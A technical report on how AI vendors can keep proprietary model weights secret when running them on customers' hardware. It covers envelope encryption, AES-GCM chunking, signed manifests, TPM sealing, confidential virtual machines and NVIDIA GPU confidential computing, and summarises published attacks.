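# How an AI vendor can keep control of model weights running on a customer's hardware

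## What a model vendor wants to control once its weights leave its premises

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces. A large language model has hundreds of billions of them or more, stored in ordinary files. Anyone who has those files and the matching code can run the model, so companies that build proprietary models have mostly kept the weights on servers they control and sold access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. OpenAI wrote in an October 2023 post, later quoted by VentureBeat, that it shared the weights of its proprietary models with nobody outside the company except its partner Microsoft.

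Some customers cannot send their data out on those terms. *AWS permitirá ejecutar Claude dentro de los centros de datos* (Infobae, 2026) reports that banks in Turkey must keep systems and data inside the country, and that many Brazilian law firms need their clients' files to stay in their own data centres. GitLab (2026), which sells tools for programmers, says that a bank that sends the code for its trading algorithms to an outside AI service can breach both a data-processing agreement and the sector's rules. Distrust is another reason to keep data in-house. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both just faced public disputes over what data their systems accessed and kept.

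The customer wants to run the model where its data is kept, but the vendor would rather have the data sent to its own machines. An ordinary computer cannot satisfy them both. To answer a prompt, it turns the text into numbers and multiplies them by the weights, layer after layer. It needs both in readable form to do this, so whoever runs the machine can read both. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic, in *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), judged them too immature for the scale and speed that AI models need. The problem predates today's models. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) calls it the data–model conflict and cites MLCapsule, a design published in 2021 that ran a company's protected model in an isolated area of the user's own device.

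Vendors of leading models have recently begun moving their models into customers' data centres. In December 2026, Amazon announced in *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude models would run there on machines that its cloud division, AWS, installs and operates. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reported the same of OpenAI's models.

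### What each side has to reveal

A vendor can bring a model and a customer's data together in three basic ways. It can offer an API. It can publish the weights, or hand them over, for the customer to run unaided (here "open weights" covers both). Or it can send encrypted weights to a server on the customer's site that decrypts them only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The processor isolates the TEE so that even the server's administrator should be unable to read or alter what is inside.

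| Arrangement | What the customer reveals | What the vendor reveals | What still rests on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| API | Prompts, files and answers, in readable form | The model's answers | The customer relies on the vendor's terms of service |
| Open weights on the customer's machine | Nothing | The weights, for good | The vendor relies on a licence |
| Protected on-site deployment | Evidence of the server's hardware and software | Encrypted weights, the model's answers, and enough about its software for the customer to accept it | Both rely on the chip maker and on the software inside the TEE |

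Open weights look like the customer's best bargain, but the customer pays elsewhere. GitLab counts scarce hardware, a team to run it, and models that trail the best ones by months. (GitLab was promoting an alternative when it drew up that list.)

NVIDIA, whose processors most of these systems use, makes a similar comparison, saying that an API protects the vendor's property, open weights protect the customer's data, and its confidential computing protects both. Confidential computing is computation inside a TEE that can also prove to outsiders what it is running. Protecting both is a fair description of the technology's purpose, but it overstates what the technology achieves. NVIDIA's own *Trust & Threat Model* excludes physical attack, flaws in the software inside the TEE, a corrupt administrator of the key service, and malicious software supplied by the vendor itself from the threats it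 covers.

The barrier that stops the customer from reading the weights also stops it from seeing what the vendor's software does with its prompts. NVIDIA expects the parties to agree beforehand on signed software, permitted network connections and logging rules, with source review or an outside audit for stricter cases. Pattern Labs and Anthropic go further. They say every party should be able to audit the source code and have assurance that the program on the machine matches it, since a vendor that builds the program alone could secretly add a way to read the data. The server's operator also faces a risk. According to NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, a sealed program from another company may contain malicious code and try to break out into the rest of the system.

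### Five aims behind the word "control"

A vendor that says it wants to keep control of a model may want to keep the weights secret, limit where they run and who can run them, end access, keep its safeguards in place, or trace a leak. A mechanism that serves one of these aims can be useless for another, so many claims about "protected" models are unimpressive once one asks which aim the protection serves.

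The vendor's first concern is keeping the weights secret, because many of its other controls depend on that. A customer with a readable copy can run it anywhere, keep it after the contract ends, and leave out the vendor's filters. Weights are also unusually easy to take whole. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* contrasts the weights, which are a single digital object, with research know-how, which is scattered over code, documents and people's heads. A contract can forbid copying, but according to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026), the vendor has no technical means of enforcing the contract once the weights have left its data centre.

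A vendor may also want to limit where a model runs and who uses it. It might license the weights for one server in one country, and *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes licences bound to a particular device's hardware, so that a copied file would not work on another machine. Keeping the weights secret does not control who uses the model on the permitted machine, because an unauthorised person with a working login can use it without copying them. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) covered a report that an unauthorised group had been using Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to about 40 companies. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through an outside supplier's environment.

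Ending access means that the model stops working for a customer when a contract lapses or a machine turns out to be unsafe. A vendor can close an API account, but if the model runs on the customer's hardware, the vendor has to set it up in advance to depend on something that must be renewed. This is usually a lease, which is permission to use a key or a model for a limited time. Of the vendor's aims, this one threatens the customer most directly, because the customer's operations may come to depend on a model that another company can switch off.

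A vendor's safeguards are the refusals it has trained into a model and the filters it runs around the model. To keep them in place, the vendor needs assurance that the weights and surrounding software are the ones it approved. It would need this assurance of integrity even if the weights were public. Customers can want the same assurance. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a server that computes a fingerprint of the weights it has loaded and includes it in signed evidence. An outsider can then check, without seeing the weights, that the running model is one an auditor has tested, for example for resistance to malicious prompts.

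If model weights leak, a vendor wants to trace the copy to its source. In January 2024, a model close to GPT-4 in performance appeared on the internet under the name "Miqu". VentureBeat reported a post in which Arthur Mensch, head of the French vendor Mistral, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. The copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help to show where a copy came from. A vendor that can name the leaker may sue, and other customers may take more care, but a lawsuit doesn't remove the copies that strangers have already downloaded.

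### The terms needed for the rest

Data can be in transit over a network, at rest on a disk, or in use in memory while a program works on it. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that common tools encrypt network traffic and disks, but a running program has traditionally kept its data unencrypted in memory, where the operating system and anyone with high enough privileges can read it.

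Symmetric encryption uses the same secret key to scramble and restore data. It is fast, so it suits very large files. A typical key is 256 bits (32 bytes) long. The scrambled file looks like noise to anyone without the key. Getting the key to the right recipient and nobody else is difficult.

In public-key encryption, the recipient creates two linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. Because the method is slow, people normally use it to send a short symmetric key, then encrypt the data itself with that key.

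A digest is a short value that a computer calculates from a file of any length. Changing even one bit of the file produces a very different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same digest. A measurement is a digest of a machine's firmware, software or settings that the machine records as it loads them.

A digital signature also uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key calculates the signature from the message's digest, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the digest. The check shows that somebody used the private key, but not who. As Help Net Security points out, a signature made with a key that an attacker has extracted from a chip is therefore as valid as any other.

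A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects data in use. The processor encrypts the protected program's memory, keeps the keys inside the chip, and turns off debugging features that would let an administrator inspect the program. A TEE often covers a whole virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software that shares a physical computer with others. A virtual machine protected this way is called a confidential virtual machine (CVM).

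Remote attestation lets a distant party find out what a TEE contains. The machine sends its measurements, signed with an attestation key held in its hardware. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the factory fuses this key into NVIDIA's GPUs, and no software can read it. The distant party checks the signature and compares the measurements with approved ones, called reference values.

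### Who might take the weights

From here on, this report uses the example of a model with one trillion parameters (another word for weights here), each stored in one byte. Its weights take up 10<sup>12</sup> bytes, or 1 terabyte (TB). Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the largest models of 2025 at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. The example model runs on one server with eight GPUs, the processors that do the multiplying, so each GPU holds 125 gigabytes of weights if the software divides them evenly. Such servers are on the market, and NVIDIA lists some that extend confidential computing across up to eight GPUs and encrypt the links between them. A terabyte fits on a pocket-sized drive and crosses a 10-gigabit network connection in under fifteen minutes.

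Someone who steals a drive has the least access, because they get only the stored files. Encryption protects the weights from this thief as long as the key is kept somewhere else, but the thief can keep the encrypted files and decrypt them if the key ever leaks.

A remote intruder gets further by running code on the server, or on a machine beside it, while the model is working. How much the intruder can read depends on the privileges gained in the break-in. The system administrator legitimately has the highest privileges, and on an ordinary server can copy any disk, read any program's memory and restart the machine with altered software. Confidential computing helps most against someone with this level of access. NVIDIA claims protection against an administrator who reads the CVM's memory, takes weights off the disk or attaches debugging tools.

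The owner with tools and unlimited time can do all of this and can also open the case, attach instruments to the wiring between the chips, and keep trying. Published threat models treat this attacker differently. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body whose threat model Pattern Labs and Anthropic adopt, counts the machine's owner as an attacker, but aims only to ensure that attacks are not "economically or logically viable". NVIDIA's threat model covers a customer who attacks only through software, but it excludes physical attacks and side channels (clues, such as timing or power use, that a computation gives off). A 2024 report by the research institute RAND, as summarised by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, calls for TEEs that resist physical attack when a model has dangerous capabilities. A vendor of such a model cannot meet that standard by relying on NVIDIA's stated guarantees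 alone.

This ranking considers only access, but attackers also differ in skill and money. According to the summary in Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the same RAND report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack weights and considers attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states. A technician with a key to the server room may not know how to use a probe, but an intelligence service that has bribed the technician would. A machine can therefore be unsafe even when the customer is honest.

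### Why owning the machine changes the problem

Cloud companies adopted confidential computing largely to reassure tenants, the customers who rent their machines. Tenants worry about other tenants and the occasional dishonest employee of the cloud company. Neither can usually spend hours alone with the hardware, and the cloud company has guards, records and a reputation to lose if someone does. When the weights run on a customer's premises, no third party guards the hardware unless the vendor pays a company like AWS to do it. The customer, which might gain from copying the weights, runs the building, decides who enters the server room, controls the network connection, and can buy a second server to practise attacks on. Imran Siddique of OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company that published a standard for this situation in September 2026, told Help Net Security that the standard "protects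 the model from the customer".

Film studios have faced the same problem for decades, because a player in the viewer's home has to decrypt a film to show it. In 1999 programmers extracted a key from a software DVD player, which broke the protection on discs already in stores. A model vendor is somewhat better placed because it has a few known customers instead of millions of anonymous ones, but one successful copy is still enough for it to lose control of the weights.

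The usual method leaves the machine with the customer but tries to make it block access to the weights. The vendor encrypts the 1 TB model's weights with a symmetric key, keeps the key, and ships the encrypted weights, which the customer can store anywhere. The customer's server starts a CVM with software that both sides have approved, and the CPU and GPUs produce signed measurements of what they are running. A key broker, a service that the vendor controls or trusts, compares these measurements with the reference values and, if they match, sends the key in a form that only this CVM can open. The CVM decrypts the weights into protected memory, spreads them over the eight GPUs and begins to answer prompts, which the vendor never sees. According to NVIDIA, the check typically happens once, at start-up, so it does not slow down individual requests. This also means that, unless the vendor adds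 some form of renewal, nobody checks the machine again while the model is running.

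## Encrypting weights for delivery and storage

Encrypting a 1 TB weight file lets the vendor guard a 32-byte key instead of the file, so it has to decide how many keys to make and where to keep them. Large storage systems commonly use envelope encryption, in which one key encrypts another.

Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* describes a procedure that a model vendor could follow. The vendor would generate a random data key, encrypt the weights with it, and then encrypt, or wrap, the data key with a wrapping key that never leaves the vendor's key service. The service may keep the wrapping key in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without revealing them. The vendor would ship the wrapped data key with the encrypted weights. To decrypt the weights, the customer's server must send the wrapped key to the service, which returns the data key if the server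 passes the vendor's checks.

This arrangement makes a wrapping key easy to replace. As AWS's *About data encryption* points out, the owner has to re-encrypt only the data keys, which are a few dozen bytes each, and can leave the bulk data alone. Replacing the wrapping key doesn't help if a data key has leaked, because the thief no longer needs the wrapped copy.

### One key for each customer and version

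Google Cloud advises generating a new data key every time data is written, and never using one key for two users' data. Suppose a vendor has sent five versions of its model to each of 40 customers. If all 200 shipments used the same data key, a leaked key could decrypt every one of them. If each shipment had its own key, a leaked key could decrypt only one version of the model at one customer.

Separate keys for each customer protect the weights less than they seem to. If all 40 customers run the same version, a thief who has one customer's file and key already has the model, and the other 39 keys no longer keep it secret. Separate keys for each version do more for secrecy, because the old key can't decrypt the next model.

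Separate keys for each customer are still useful. A vendor may have trained some copies further on a customer's private data, and a key leaked from another customer should not decrypt those copies. The vendor can also stop unwrapping one customer's key without affecting the others, and a key that turns up on the internet identifies the customer whose file it decrypts. However, each customer then needs a separate 1 TB encrypted file. A vendor could instead encrypt the weights once and wrap the same data key 40 times, but then a key leaked from any customer would decrypt every copy.

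### Cutting a terabyte into chunks

Vendors usually encrypt weights with AES-GCM. AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, encrypts 16-byte blocks. GCM (Galois/Counter Mode) extends it to longer data by encrypting a series of counter values and combining each result with the next 16 bytes of the file. GCM also produces an authentication tag, a checksum of up to 16 bytes that nobody can feasibly forge without the key. If even one bit of the encrypted file has changed, the tag no longer matches and decryption fails. Each encryption needs a nonce, a number used only once with a given key, which sets the counter's starting value.

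The counter has 32 bits, so it repeats after 2<sup>32</sup> blocks of 16 bytes, or 64 GiB. *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2007), the US standard for GCM, limits one call to 2<sup>39</sup> − 256 bits, or 2<sup>36</sup> − 32 bytes, so the example model needs at least 15 calls. Smith (2017) reported in *RFC Errata* that an internet standard had set this limit one byte too high.

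In practice a vendor would cut it much finer. A tag covers everything in its call, so a program that loads a 64 GiB piece has to process all of it before it knows whether any of it is genuine. With chunks of 64 MiB, it can check each one in a fraction of a second, work on several at once, and replace a damaged chunk without fetching the rest again. The count is:

10<sup>12</sup> bytes ÷ 67,108,864 bytes ≈ 14,901.2

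This makes 14,902 chunks, the last about 11 MB. A 12-byte nonce and a 16-byte tag for each chunk add about 417 kB in total, less than a millionth of the file.

Nonces take almost no space to store, but reusing one with the same key is a serious security failure. If two chunks share a key and nonce, the cipher combines both with identical output, so an attacker who combines the encrypted chunks cancels that output and learns how the underlying weights differ. Reuse can also let the attacker forge tags. Dworkin caps the probability of a repeat at 2<sup>−32</sup>, about one in four billion. Random 12-byte nonces for 14,902 chunks have a repeat probability of roughly 10<sup>−21</sup>, far below that limit. Numbering the chunks from zero also avoids repeats within a version, but a vendor that does this and encrypts version 2 with the key from version 1 repeats every nonce. Using a new data key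 for each version prevents this.

The 64 GiB limit may not last. NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposes a wider variant of GCM with a 64-bit counter, though as of June 2026 the agency had not yet drafted the standard. Small chunks would still be worthwhile for the other reasons.

### The signed manifest

A valid tag shows that a chunk is intact, but not that it is in the right place. Someone who controls the disk could swap two chunks, leave out the last thousand, or restore one from an older shipment that used the same key. A customer might want to restore a whole old version if its refusals were weaker or its software had a known flaw.

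One defence is to build each chunk's position into its encryption. *Random-Access AEAD for Fast Lightweight Online Encryption* describes a scheme called STREAM, which puts the chunk's number into its nonce along with a flag that marks the final chunk. A chunk in the wrong position then fails to decrypt, and a shortened file lacks its final flag. Google's Tink library uses a related scheme. According to Google's *Streaming Authenticated Encryption with Associated Data (Streaming AEAD)*, nobody can remove or reorder its segments or move them into another file. But Google warns that an attacker can still cut the file short if the program reading it mistakes a decryption error for the end of the file.

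Government customers may rule out both schemes. Fábrega and colleagues found that neither STREAM nor Tink chooses nonces in a way that FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic modules, allows. They worked with the data company Snowflake to design an alternative, FLOE, to meet that standard.

A vendor can also send a manifest, a signed list of everything in the shipment. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that lists the digest of every file in a model, including settings as well as weights, and puts one signature over the whole list. The vendor can do the same for encrypted chunks by signing a list of the model's name, its version and the digests of all 14,902 chunks in order. This list takes about half a megabyte. The loading program checks the signature with the vendor's public key, then compares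 each chunk with the digest listed for its position, which reveals any swapped, outdated or missing chunks.

Because these digests cover the encrypted chunks, the customer can run the same check without the data key and confirm that a shipment came from the vendor before loading any of the contents onto its machines.

A signature doesn't expire, so a complete old shipment with its own old manifest still passes all these tests. The Update Framework's *Security*, which covers attacks on software updates, calls this a rollback attack and requires that a client never accept files older than those it has already seen. The framework's *Roles and metadata* describes a file that lists version numbers so that clients can check this. But if the customer's server records the newest version on an ordinary disk, the customer can erase that record by restoring an earlier copy of the disk. The vendor can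 instead use a hardware counter that only goes up, or it can stop unwrapping the data keys of withdrawn versions, which is only possible if each version has its own key.

### How long loading takes

*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how much time encryption adds to loading. It extended Safetensors, a popular file format for model weights, by encrypting each tensor (one table of weights) with its own data key. A tensor of about 300 MiB took 0.41 seconds to load, including 0.055 seconds for decryption. Most of the remaining time went to copying data in memory and converting it for Python, the programming language most AI software uses.

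That is a decryption rate of about 5.5 gigabytes a second. For the example model, with assumed speeds for the drive and the link to the GPUs, loading would take:

| Step | Speed | Time for 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Read the chunks from one fast solid-state drive | 7 GB/s | 143 seconds |
| Decrypt them at the measured rate | 5.5 GB/s | 182 seconds |
| Send the weights to the eight GPUs | 10 GB/s in total | 100 seconds |

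These steps take about seven minutes when run one after another. A program that overlaps them takes little more than the time of the slowest step, decryption, which is about three minutes. Spreading decryption over several processor cores would make the drive the bottleneck instead.

Less carefully written software is much slower. When Zhu and colleagues loaded all of Qwen3-32B (about 65 GB) through the NumPy library, it took 95 seconds encrypted and 41 seconds unencrypted. At those speeds, the example model would take about 24 minutes to load encrypted and 10 minutes unencrypted. Memory use also peaked at nearly three times the size of the model, which would be nearly 3 TB for the example model, so a practical loader has to pass the weights to the GPUs in chunks. With either kind of software, the delay occurs when the model starts, not on each prompt.

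### Where the encryption can sit

Zhu and colleagues build encryption into the model file. The tensors stay encrypted on disk, and the loading program decrypts them as it needs them. The file's header stays readable so that existing tools can find each tensor, but anyone with the file can also read the tensors' names and shapes, which reveal much of the model's design. A vendor that wants to keep the design secret would have to hide the header too.

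Their format includes rules about where the model may run. The loading program checks some of them, but a customer who controls the machine can alter that program, so the vendor can rely only on the rules that the remote key broker enforces. The format also lets a vendor encrypt only some of the tensors. Encrypting 10% of them added about 5% to the time it took to save a model, but Zhu and colleagues chose those tensors at random and didn't test what an attacker could do with the other 90%. Partial encryption might suit a company that has modified a public model, but it makes little sense for a vendor whose whole model is secret.

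Encryption can also cover container images, the standard packages for shipping server software. A library called ocicrypt encrypts the layers of files that make up an image. Its code documentation, *package blockcipher*, lists AES in counter mode with a separate authentication code instead of GCM, so GCM's 64 GiB limit doesn't apply. *OCIcrypt*, a guide for the container tool nerdctl, describes a basic set-up that keeps the private key in a folder on the host, where the customer's administrator can read it. The guide also warns that the container's settings stay unencrypted, so a vendor should not put a password there.

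Ocicrypt serves a vendor better when the image is decrypted inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* combines ocicrypt with a confidential virtual machine (CVM) that itself fetches the image and gets the key from a key broker. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes a similar project, in which decryption happens only in the TEE's encrypted memory.

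Disk encryption works at a lower level, on blocks of storage rather than individual files. On Linux, dm-crypt encrypts and decrypts the blocks, and the LUKS format stores the volume's key, wrapped with a passphrase or another secret. Once the volume is unlocked, its files appear unencrypted to programs on that operating system, and the system's administrator can copy any of them. If the host unlocks the volume instead of the CVM, the host's administrator can therefore copy the weights.

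Ordinary disk encryption has no authentication tags, so it doesn't reliably detect changes. For data that never changes, such as weights, Linux offers dm-verity. It divides a volume into blocks, usually of 4 KiB, and calculates a digest of each. It then packs the digests into blocks and calculates digests of those, repeating this until a single root digest remains. For 1 TB this means about 244 million data blocks, four levels of digests and 7.9 GB of extra storage. Whenever a program reads a block, the system checks it against the chain of digests up to the root. If the vendor puts the root digest in its signed manifest, any other version of the volume fails the check. dm-verity doesn't keep the data secret, so the vendor has to combine it with encryption.

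A self-encrypting drive encrypts and decrypts data in its own electronics. It generates and stores the data key, and the customer sets a password that unlocks the drive. Once unlocked, the drive decrypts data for any connected computer, usually until it loses power. *Self-Encrypting Disks Pose Self-Decrypting Risks* (Müller, Latzo and Freiling, 2012) showed that an attacker could move an unlocked drive's data cable to another computer without interrupting the power, and read everything on the drive.

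| Where the encryption sits | Who holds the key | What becomes readable after unlocking |
|---|---|---|
| Model file | The vendor's key broker, until it sends the key to the loading program | The weights in that program's memory |
| Container image layers | The host's administrator in the plain set-up, or the vendor's key broker if a CVM fetches the image | The unpacked files, on the host or inside the CVM |
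| Disk volume (LUKS) | Whoever runs the operating system that unlocks it | Every file on the volume, for that system's administrator |
| Self-encrypting drive | The drive, with a password set by the customer | The whole drive, for any computer connected to it |

Drives can also implement encryption badly. *Self-Encrypting Deception* (Meijer and van Gastel, 2019) reverse-engineered the firmware of several Crucial and Samsung solid-state drives. Some of the drives only compared the password with a stored value and could compute the data key without it. With physical possession of such a drive, the researchers could alter its firmware to skip the comparison and decrypt the data without the password. These were mostly consumer models, and a good data-centre drive may not have the flaw, but a buyer can't tell from the label.

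### Sealing a disk key to the machine

A server that restarts at night has nobody there to type a passphrase. A common solution is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip, or an equivalent function inside the processor. As the machine starts, it records measurements of its software in the TPM's registers. Software can change a register only by adding a measurement, and the TPM replaces the old value with a digest of that value and the new measurement, so software can't set the register to a value of its choice.

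Sealing a disk key means encrypting it so that the TPM releases it only when chosen registers hold expected values. If someone moves the drive to another computer, they can't unlock it without the original machine's TPM. If someone starts the original machine with altered software, the registers differ and the TPM withholds the key. But a thief who takes the whole server can switch it on, and it will start normally and unlock its own disk. The data's protection then depends on the login screen and the TPM itself.

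Published attacks have succeeded against each part of this arrangement. In *Extracting BitLocker Keys from a TPM* (2019), Andzakovic attached instruments to the wires between a laptop's TPM and the rest of the machine, recorded the disk key sent over them, and could then decrypt the drive. The attack worked on machines that had a separate TPM chip, sent the key unencrypted and didn't ask the user for a PIN. Software can defeat simple listening by encrypting the traffic on those wires.

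Moving the TPM into the processor removes the exposed wires, but Jacob, Werling and colleagues broke one such design in *faulTPM* (2023). With two to three hours of access to the machine, they disturbed the power supply of AMD processors at precise moments and extracted the secret that protects the TPM's stored data. This defeated disk encryption that relied on the TPM alone, and it let them guess a PIN without the TPM limiting their attempts.

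A third attack needs no instruments on the circuit board. In *Bypassing Disk Encryption on Systems with Automatic TPM2 Unlock* (2025), a developer writing as oddlama replaced the encrypted Linux partition with a fake one that had the same identifier and a known password. The genuine start-up software failed to open the fake partition with the TPM's key, fell back to the password, and ran a program from that partition. The registers still held their expected values, so the program could get the real key from the TPM. A correct configuration prevents this attack, which works when the start-up software doesn't check which volume it has opened.

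All three attacks require physical access to the machine, which the customer has. Sealing is a sensible way for an honest customer to protect itself from thieves, but a vendor that distrusts the customer needs a key that isn't already stored in the machine.

### Keeping decrypted weights only in memory

Many of these leaks begin with a readable copy on a disk, so a careful vendor never writes one. The server stores the encrypted chunks, decrypts them in memory and sends the weights to the GPUs. Software that needs temporary files can put them in tmpfs, a Linux file system that keeps its files in memory. NVIDIA lists tmpfs for temporary model files in a tested configuration of a Dell server with eight GPUs.

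Decrypted weights can easily end up on disk by accident. An operating system short of memory may move some of the memory's contents, including tmpfs files, to a swap area on the disk. It may also write memory to disk when it hibernates or when a program crashes. The vendor has to turn these features off or encrypt what they write. Because the decrypted weights are kept only in memory, the server has to obtain the data key again and spend several minutes decrypting at every restart. If the server can't reach the key broker, the model stays down.

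A power cut clears the weights, the data key and the key of any unlocked volume from working memory. It leaves the encrypted chunks, the wrapped and sealed keys, and anything written to the swap area or a crash file. Memory does not clear immediately, though. Halderman, Schoen and colleagues, in *Lest We Remember* (2008), found that ordinary memory chips kept their contents for seconds to minutes without power. When they cooled the chips to about −50 °C with an upturned can of compressed air, fewer than 1% of the bits had decayed after ten minutes, which left enough time to move the chips to another machine and read them. The chips they tested were older types. In a CVM, the processor encrypts main memory with a key that disappears at power-off, so the same attack would recover only scrambled data. The customer also decides when the power goes off, and may prefer to attack while it is on.

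### Why storage encryption cannot protect a running model

Without the data key, someone who steals a drive, copies the files over the network or intercepts a shipment gets nothing usable. The vendor can therefore send the model by ordinary courier, and Zhu and colleagues suggest distributing encrypted models through public download sites. A thief could keep the files until the encryption can be broken, and the wrapped key is more likely to be vulnerable than the cipher. Experts expect AES with 256-bit keys to remain secure, but a future quantum computer could recover a data key wrapped with a public-key method such as RSA, although the model may be worthless by then.

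Encryption protects the weights only until they are used, when a program has to receive the data key and put readable weights into memory. On an ordinary server, the customer's administrator can copy the key or the weights from memory, however well the vendor encrypted the file. The vendor should therefore release the key only into memory that the administrator cannot read.

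## Keeping weights unreadable while the model runs

A confidential virtual machine (CVM) has memory that the administrator can't read, but the weights only pass through it on their way to the GPUs. Once the key broker has released the data key for the 1 TB example model, the customer's host reads the encrypted chunks from the disk into memory that it shares with the CVM. The CVM copies them into its private memory and decrypts them there. The CVM's GPU driver then encrypts the weights again, because they have to cross the server's wiring to reach the GPUs. *PipeLLM* (2024) explains that this encryption is separate from the one that protects the CVM's memory. Each GPU decrypts its share into its own memory, where the weights stay while the model runs.

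| Where the weights are | What protects them | Who could read them |
|---|---|---|
| Disk and shared memory | The vendor's data key | Anyone who obtains that key |
| The CVM's private memory | The CPU encrypts it and keeps the host out | Software inside the CVM |
| The path from CPU to GPU | A key that the driver and the GPU share | The driver and the GPU |
| GPU memory | The GPU refuses access from outside | Programs that the CVM runs on the GPU, the GPU's firmware, and anyone able to probe inside the chip package |

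The weights are therefore readable in two kinds of trusted execution environment (TEE), one on the CPU and one on each GPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a design that needs only the TEE on the accelerator, which receives the key while the CPU passes along data it can't read. NVIDIA's GPUs, however, depend on a confidential virtual machine (CVM) on the CPU to configure them, so a break-in at the CVM also undermines the GPU's protection, as *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains.

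### How AMD and Intel processors shield a virtual machine

On an ordinary server, the hypervisor, the program that runs the host's virtual machines, can read all their memory. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX are processor features that prevent this. The processor gives each confidential virtual machine (CVM) its own temporary key, which the hypervisor never has. A circuit in the memory controller uses the key to encrypt data the CVM writes to the memory chips and decrypt it when the CVM reads it back. Programs inside the CVM run unchanged.

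Encryption alone doesn't stop the hypervisor from tampering with memory. A virtual machine numbers its own pages of memory (a page is usually 4 KiB), and the hypervisor keeps the table that maps each page to a place in physical memory. A malicious hypervisor could swap two of the CVM's pages or restore an old copy of one without decrypting anything, and a program would then work on the wrong data.

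SEV-SNP prevents this with another table, the reverse map table, which has an entry for every page of physical memory. Each entry records which CVM owns the page and the page number that CVM uses for it. If the hypervisor tries to write to the page or assigns it a different number, the processor blocks the access. The CVM also has to accept each page before using it, so the hypervisor can't substitute a new one undetected.

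TDX instead puts a small program signed by Intel, the TDX module, between the hypervisor and the CVM. The module runs in a processor mode that the hypervisor can't enter, and it manages the table for the CVM's private pages. The hypervisor has to call the module to add or remove a page, and the call fails if the page already belongs to another CVM.

These checks stop software on the host from reading the weights. They offer much less protection against someone who inserts a device between the processor and its memory chips, and flaws in the chip makers' firmware can defeat them.

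Under both designs, the host still decides when the CVM runs and how much memory it gets, carries its disk and network traffic, and can switch it off. Gu and colleagues note that whoever controls the host can deny service at will, and NVIDIA doesn't guarantee availability. Stopping the model doesn't reveal its weights to the customer. But the customer can also cut the CVM's connection to the vendor, so the vendor can't count on a shutdown message getting through. The host can also learn something about what the CVM is doing by interrupting it at chosen moments.

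SEV-SNP and TDX don't protect the weights from software inside the CVM. Many companies manage their servers with Kubernetes, which normally lets an administrator open a command line inside a running program. The administrator could use that command line to copy the weights. NVIDIA's design for Kubernetes therefore runs an agent in the CVM that rejects any command a fixed policy doesn't allow.

NVIDIA also offers an arrangement without a customer-run hypervisor, which it calls Confidential Bare Metal. The model's owner controls all the software on a dedicated server, including the host software. NVIDIA says this arrangement still requires trusting the model owner's administrators, but not the company that owns the infrastructure. In an on-site deployment, the customer houses a server it doesn't administer.

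### How the GPU joins the protected area

On an ordinary server, the administrator can read a GPU's memory and change its settings over PCIe, the connection between the CPU and devices such as GPUs. NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode blocks this access, but the company has published few details of how it does so. Gu and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University reconstructed much of the design on an H100, a Hopper-generation GPU. They added monitoring code to NVIDIA's open-source drivers and intercepted what its closed-source software exchanged with those drivers.

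The protection starts with a secret identity key that NVIDIA burns into each GPU during manufacture. Only a security processor inside the GPU can use it. NVIDIA issues a certificate for the matching public key, which lets the CVM check that it is dealing with a genuine GPU and not with an imitation that the customer has programmed to record the weights. (The GPU also uses this identity to vouch for the key that signs its attestation evidence.)

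The driver and the GPU then open an encrypted session using SPDM, an industry standard for authenticating devices. They agree on a master secret and derive 44 keys from it on an H100, with separate keys for different engines and directions of traffic. Of these, 32 belong to the copy engines, the parts of the GPU that move large amounts of data. The GPU can't reach into the CVM's private memory, so a block of weights travels like this:

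1. The driver encrypts the block with AES-GCM in the CVM's private memory.
2. It puts the encrypted block in a staging buffer, a stretch of ordinary memory that the host can read.
3. A copy engine fetches the block over PCIe.
4. The copy engine checks the authentication tag and decrypts the block into a protected region of the GPU's memory.

Results come back the same way in reverse. Each channel counts its messages, so the GPU rejects an old block if someone resends it. Without this encryption, a customer could record the weights as they crossed the connection. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) cites an earlier attack, Hermes, that rebuilt neural networks exactly from PCIe traffic alone.

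A firewall in the GPU blocks the host from the protected memory and from most of the GPU's control registers. Gu and colleagues tested the registers by reading a 16 MB address range four bytes at a time. With confidential computing on, 99.78% of the roughly 4.2 million reads returned zero, but 1,042 returned a value. NVIDIA doesn't document what most of these registers do, so an outsider can't judge whether any of them matter. Resetting the GPU doesn't expose the weights, because the GPU deletes the session keys and wipes its memory before the host can access that memory again.

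The researchers found leaks in the session, but none that exposed weights. The driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU but leaves their headers readable. A host can therefore follow the GPU's activity and may be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands. The time a large transfer takes also reveals some information about its size.

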